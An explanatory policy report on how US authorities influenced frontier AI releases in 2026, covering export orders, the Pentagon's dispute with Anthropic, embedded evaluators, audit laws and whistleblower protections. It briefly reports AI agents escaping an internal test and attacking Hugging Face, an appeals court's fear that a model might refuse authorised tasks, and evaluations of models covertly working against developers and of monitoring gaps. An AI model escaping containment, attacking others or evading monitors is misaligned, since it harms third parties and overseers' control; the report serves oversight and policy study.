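Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, Lutnick let listed trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

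On the day the controls ended, Anthropic publicly promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks (ways around those safeguards), and a share of its computing power for government tests. No law required Anthropic to provide any of this. Anthropic describes the commitments as partly existing work and partly new proposals, so it is unclear whether they were a condition for lifting the order.

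### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in certain countries will get the company's product.

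Both provisions concern exports, but Fable 5 stayed on Anthropic's cloud servers, and foreign customers used it remotely. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The Harvard Law Review adds that the military intelligence rule applies to users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from all countries.

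A court might have resolved this when Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. But Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore still make the same legal claim against another developer.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

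Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked rather than ordered OpenAI to limit its next model release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

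On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", according to a company statement reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI gave officials the partners' names. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, describes a stronger government role, in which the administration would approve customers case by case.

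CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, the company announced that it would release GPT-5.6 publicly two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

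The official was right about the law, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to limit the release. But OpenAI accepted the limits within two weeks of the order to Anthropic, and said publicly that it did not want this process to become the long-term default. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. A developer could reasonably conclude that refusing a request might lead to an order. Fear of an order probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason for agreeing, because Axios reported that it had started working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

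### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, which had begun months earlier, the Defense Department wanted fewer restrictions. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin found the two threats inconsistent, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential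 to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department then issued two formal designations under different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains.

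The courts reached different results. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She also ruled that one of the designations was unlawful, because the statute behind it concerns sabotage by an adversary and does not let the secretary bar contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

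On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges held that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter under this law. The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

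Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, yet it kept its two limits. Procurement would give the government even less influence over a company that sells little to it. The appeals court's reasoning may also discourage safety work, because a developer that builds refusals into a model for military use now gives the department a possible reason to exclude that developer.

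### What each power can compel

| Power | What it can compel | Use on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A licence before foreigners get a technology, with criminal penalties | Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Procurement | Nothing directly, but the government can stop buying and keep a product out of contractors' government work | Defense Department's measures against Anthropic, from February 2026 |
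| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders, and reports from industry | Reports on large training runs under President Biden. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic |
| Security clearances | Security conditions for companies that want classified work | Anthropic has one. No publicly known withdrawal |
| Power and land | Conditions on building permits, grid connections and leases of public land | No publicly known use to change a release |
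| Threat of legislation | Nothing by itself | White House talk of compulsory testing, May 2026 |

The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company supply something than to stopping a release. Nobody has tested in court whether it could force a developer to provide a model without its usual limits. Biden invoked the Act in a 2023 executive order that made companies report their largest training runs, but Trump later revoked the order.

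Security clearances matter only to companies that want classified work. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and the disputed limits on Claude were already in place at the time.

Control over electricity and land is a slow way to influence releases. Officials can delay a data centre, but that won't stop a company from releasing a model it has already trained. In January 2025, Biden ordered companies building AI data centres on federal land to evaluate the security implications of models they developed there. Six months later, Trump revoked this order too.

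The effect of threatened legislation is the hardest to assess. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared a possible testing system to the approval of new drugs, according to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements with CAISI at about the same time. The prospect of compulsory testing may have encouraged them to sign, but they could also have had other reasons.

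### Ball's argument that this was licensing

Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional in late June that Trump's executive order had created a compulsory licensing system in practice. He cited what had happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. He objected mainly that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

Ball thinks delays would be expensive, because a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Investors in data centres also expect to serve customers worldwide. He also argues that developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, and that restricting access leaves a powerful technology with organisations that already have a lot of power.

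He worked for OpenAI, which was waiting to release GPT-5.6 when he wrote this, but he noted that the post did not represent the company's views. He wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard. Both models were due for general release by 9 July, but officials did not finish their testing framework until August. His complaint about the missing standard was more accurate. Anthropic knew which technique it had to block, but the government never announced how reliably Anthropic had to block it, or what GPT-5.6 had to achieve.

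Ball also puts too much weight on the executive order. The Commerce Department's power over Fable 5 came from older export laws, so it could issue a similar letter even if Trump cancelled the order. The Fable 5 letter literally required a licence for the foreign users it covered. "Licensing" is a less accurate description of OpenAI's treatment, because the company faced pressure but no stated penalty.

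### When speed and secrecy are justified

A government that learns of a way to turn a public model into a hacking tool has good reason to act before explaining why. A long public consultation would give attackers time to use the technique, and a detailed explanation could teach it to them. Kessler told Congress that licence applications need sign-off from other departments, but private letters like the one to Anthropic do not. A staggered release also gives intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments get the model. Mayer Brown, despite its doubts about the law, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern.

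Judges have accepted a version of this argument. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed a financial risk to one company against judges interfering in how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict".

The need for speed explains why officials might withhold their reasons for a few days, but it is a weaker justification once the company has fixed the problem. Anthropic described the Amazon technique in general terms on 30 June, so the government could presumably have done the same. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the company their evidence in confidence that day and have a judge review the order within a week or two.

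Secrecy can also hide a weak case. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation, the government had to produce its records, which showed that its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. The export order may have had much better evidence behind it, but no court examined it before the department lifted the controls.

### What a regulatory system would add

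Published criteria would tell companies when officials are likely to intervene. Anthropic is drafting a possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can discover it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A regulator could adopt a scale like this but would need to check the scores itself, because the companies drafting the scale also sell the models or access to them.

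Published reasons would make it easier to see whether officials treat companies alike. The government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, and some observers suspected it was punishing Anthropic again, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The later request to OpenAI counts against that suspicion because it suggests officials were worried about the models' abilities. Businesses that use these models also need to understand the reasons, since they can't easily rely on a product that the government might switch off without warning.

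A legal challenge helps a company only if it is resolved quickly. Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took more than five months. Export orders are harder to challenge because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions. Anthropic negotiated instead, and Fable 5 was available again in 19 days.

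The largest gap in governments' influence is over developers' internal use of their own models. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, and no other publicly known US order has restricted a frontier developer's internal use in this way. But American employees could still have used the models for any work, including research on successor models.

The review of GPT-5.6 covered who could use the model outside OpenAI. Two days after the planned public release, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from one of OpenAI's internal tests and attacked Hugging Face.

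## Outside auditors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

In November 2026, the public learned that Anthropic had finished training three models since July without releasing them. METR listed them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. No US or EU law required Anthropic to tell the public about models it hadn't released. METR knew about them because Anthropic had invited METR's researchers in.

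Employees and outside assessors can see how a company uses models internally, which regulators mostly can't. But a company can limit what an assessor sees or publishes, and it can fire an employee.

### What METR learned about Anthropic's research

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, using staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, also with wide uncertainty.

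Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a legitimate reason to keep them from the public, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Anthropic could reduce that reliance by giving a regulator the full version in confidence.

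Even with redactions, the report helped outsiders compare the company with its own policy. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company and has access to its internal models, data and staff. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, in a programme separate from METR's research review. On 15 October, the company announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data,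 legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

The architecture exclusion could matter because some researchers worry that new designs will make a model's reasoning unreadable. Anthropic withholds architectural details for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. It generally aims to share the details when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic decides whether the stakes are high enough.

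Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its evaluation.

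Only METR has this level of access so far. Anthropic has created three tiers:

- Tier 1: evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier.
- Tier 2: evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.
- Tier 3: evaluators have similar publication rights and access comparable to an employee's.

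Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or remove them. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to let METR stay.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the main terms:

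| Assessor | Remit | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement |
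| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-on planned for early 2027. No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

These projects could uncover serious problems, but they fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI also often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*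 (2026).

OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Apollo's assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved. But if such an employee approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that managers ignored an alert. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log entry. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned an ignored alert. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it also gives the company advance notice of what its employees have told the assessors.

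None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, as thezvi points out. Embedded evaluators would be well suited to checking this.

Outside experts can also run short of time. METR and Redwood Research spent only six days on site for their report on the Hugging Face attack, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Government investigators would have faced the same messages and files, probably with fewer specialists.

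### Audit laws and proposals

OpenAI presents its November agreements as partly fulfilling its promise of outside audits under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If such agreements are enough, a company could satisfy the Accord by having several assessors each examine part of its safety work, without anyone examining all of it.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. A developer can't avoid this scrutiny by ending a voluntary agreement. But a compliance audit checks whether a company has followed the rules that apply to it. If those rules include a safety framework that the company wrote, an undemanding framework will make the audit easier to pass.

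AB 1405, one of two California bills that address the market for auditors, would in its 2025 version require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. The agency would publish a list of them and let people report misconduct. A registry can exclude fraudulent auditors, but honest ones may still worry about losing a client.

SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give companies a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. The attorney general could revoke a lax organisation's designation, but officials would first have to recognise that it was lax.

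| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders, with access and equipment from Anthropic | Anthropic can end access | The public, with redactions |
| OpenAI's agreements | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies access and computing; METR takes no fee for risk assessments | OpenAI can end access | OpenAI, and the public in part |
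| White House Accord | The company | The company | The company | The internal board committee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, but it still needs an annual audit | The developer. Officials need it too if it is to help them enforce the law |
| AB 1405, 2025 version | The client, from enrolled auditors | The client | The client | The client |
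| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from designated organisations | Mainly developers, through fees | The developer can switch; the attorney general can revoke a designation | The developer, with annual reports to the state on the certifier's work |

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 factories to test what happens when factories no longer choose and pay these auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

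Plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of 233 plants, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

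Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

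Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the researchers had changed the incentives. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore can't explain the result. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

A simple model shows why the package could work. Suppose an auditor finds a violation. If the auditor reports it, there is a probability r of losing future fees worth V. If the auditor hides it, there is a probability q of getting caught and suffering a loss of L. Honesty pays when

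qL > rV

Random assignment and central payment push r towards zero, because the factory no longer decides whether the auditor gets more work. Back-checks raise q.

An AI auditor could face much worse incentives, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose a contract is worth $5 million a year for four years, and a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending it at the start. The expected loss from writing that report is $10 million. If nobody repeats the audit and the chance of exposure is 5%, the auditor would have to lose more than $200 million when caught for honesty to be the more profitable choice. A small research organisation doesn't have that much to lose. Personal integrity and reputation can keep an auditor honest anyway, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on them.

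### What would work for AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. A government could charge developers a fee, as the US nuclear regulator charges its licensees, and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment is harder because there are only a handful of developers and few qualified audit teams, many of which already work with one of the developers. An agency could get most of the benefit by choosing each developer's auditor from a list and rotating the teams, but each new team would learn another company's secrets.

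Leaks are a reasonable worry. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels to limit who knows what, and its researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work (METR 2026). METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI. An engineer can put another probe in the same chimney, but a second AI tester may find that the developer has changed the model, or may get a different result by giving it better instructions. The model may also recognise one test and not the other. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree in ways that would look suspicious in Gujarat. Back-checks work better for claims about procedures. If the company preserves its alert log, a second auditor can read it and check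 whether staff stopped a run when company policy required it.

Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to compare each pollutant against. AI laws set no such limit for deception or loss of control, so an AI auditor has more room to play down a bad result without falsifying anything.

### Whether chosen auditors can be independent

Critics argue that companies gain credibility from respected evaluators while deciding what those evaluators see. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had the final say on what its system cards included about outside tests. An evaluator's name in a system card is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator endorsed the company's conclusions.

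The reply is that these evaluators have skills governments lack and do criticise the companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the small sample and the framing of a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. A METR employee also found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. In October, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood did the same at OpenAI.

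METR also has money, with commitments of about $71 million raised in six months. That is roughly seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre, although donors may spread the money over several years. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment from companies for risk assessments, but they do give it free access to models and computing credits. METR depends on developers mainly for access to their models, which donations can't secure.

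METR's record is good evidence against the claim that evaluators chosen by a company will always be lenient. It is weaker evidence about the auditors that companies will hire under the Accord, who may depend on fees and will report in private. A public agency could instead choose the same experts, set their remit, pay them and receive the unredacted report. That would address both objections, though the agency would need legal power to give the experts access to the company.

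Financial auditing is a compromise in which companies choose and pay their auditors, but a board that Congress created after the Enron scandal inspects audit firms and punishes bad work. A similar body for AI would need staff who can recognise a bad evaluation, but far fewer than it would need to do every evaluation itself.

### Employees and outside evaluators

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express'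 *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says its investigation found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Companies have to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even when the company has approved the conversation.

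The law gives such employees limited help. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

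SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators or journalists. Korbak had also raised concerns inside OpenAI about losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and those warnings would be closer to what the law protects than his conversations with METR. SB 53 leaves out contractors and employees without safety duties, such as a product engineer who notices an agent attacking another company. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, but it helps less with a dangerous experiment that breaks no law.

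The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law covers more people than SB 53, including former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Tam notes that Connecticut's new AI law focuses on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protections.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or serious dangers, and it would bar companies from making them sign these rights away.

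### Contracts, shares and what staff have revealed

Frontier developers pay employees partly in shares, which gives the companies another way to discourage disclosures. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel shares that departing employees had earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the clauses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial markets regulator that other OpenAI agreements had illegally discouraged employees from contacting officials. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

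Even without such clauses, an employee of a private company may depend on it for a chance to sell shares. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply to disclosures that the law doesn't protect.

Some employees have told officials things that the officials could hardly have learned otherwise. In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Testing GPT-4's abilities would not have revealed this security weakness. But Saunders had already left OpenAI, and his testimony gave senators no power to inspect the company's security.

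More often, employees have gone to the press. In 2024, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said publicly that he had warned the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that it had fired him for the warning.

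In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and its board but not the FBI, because it thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, when two people who knew about the breach told the New York Times.
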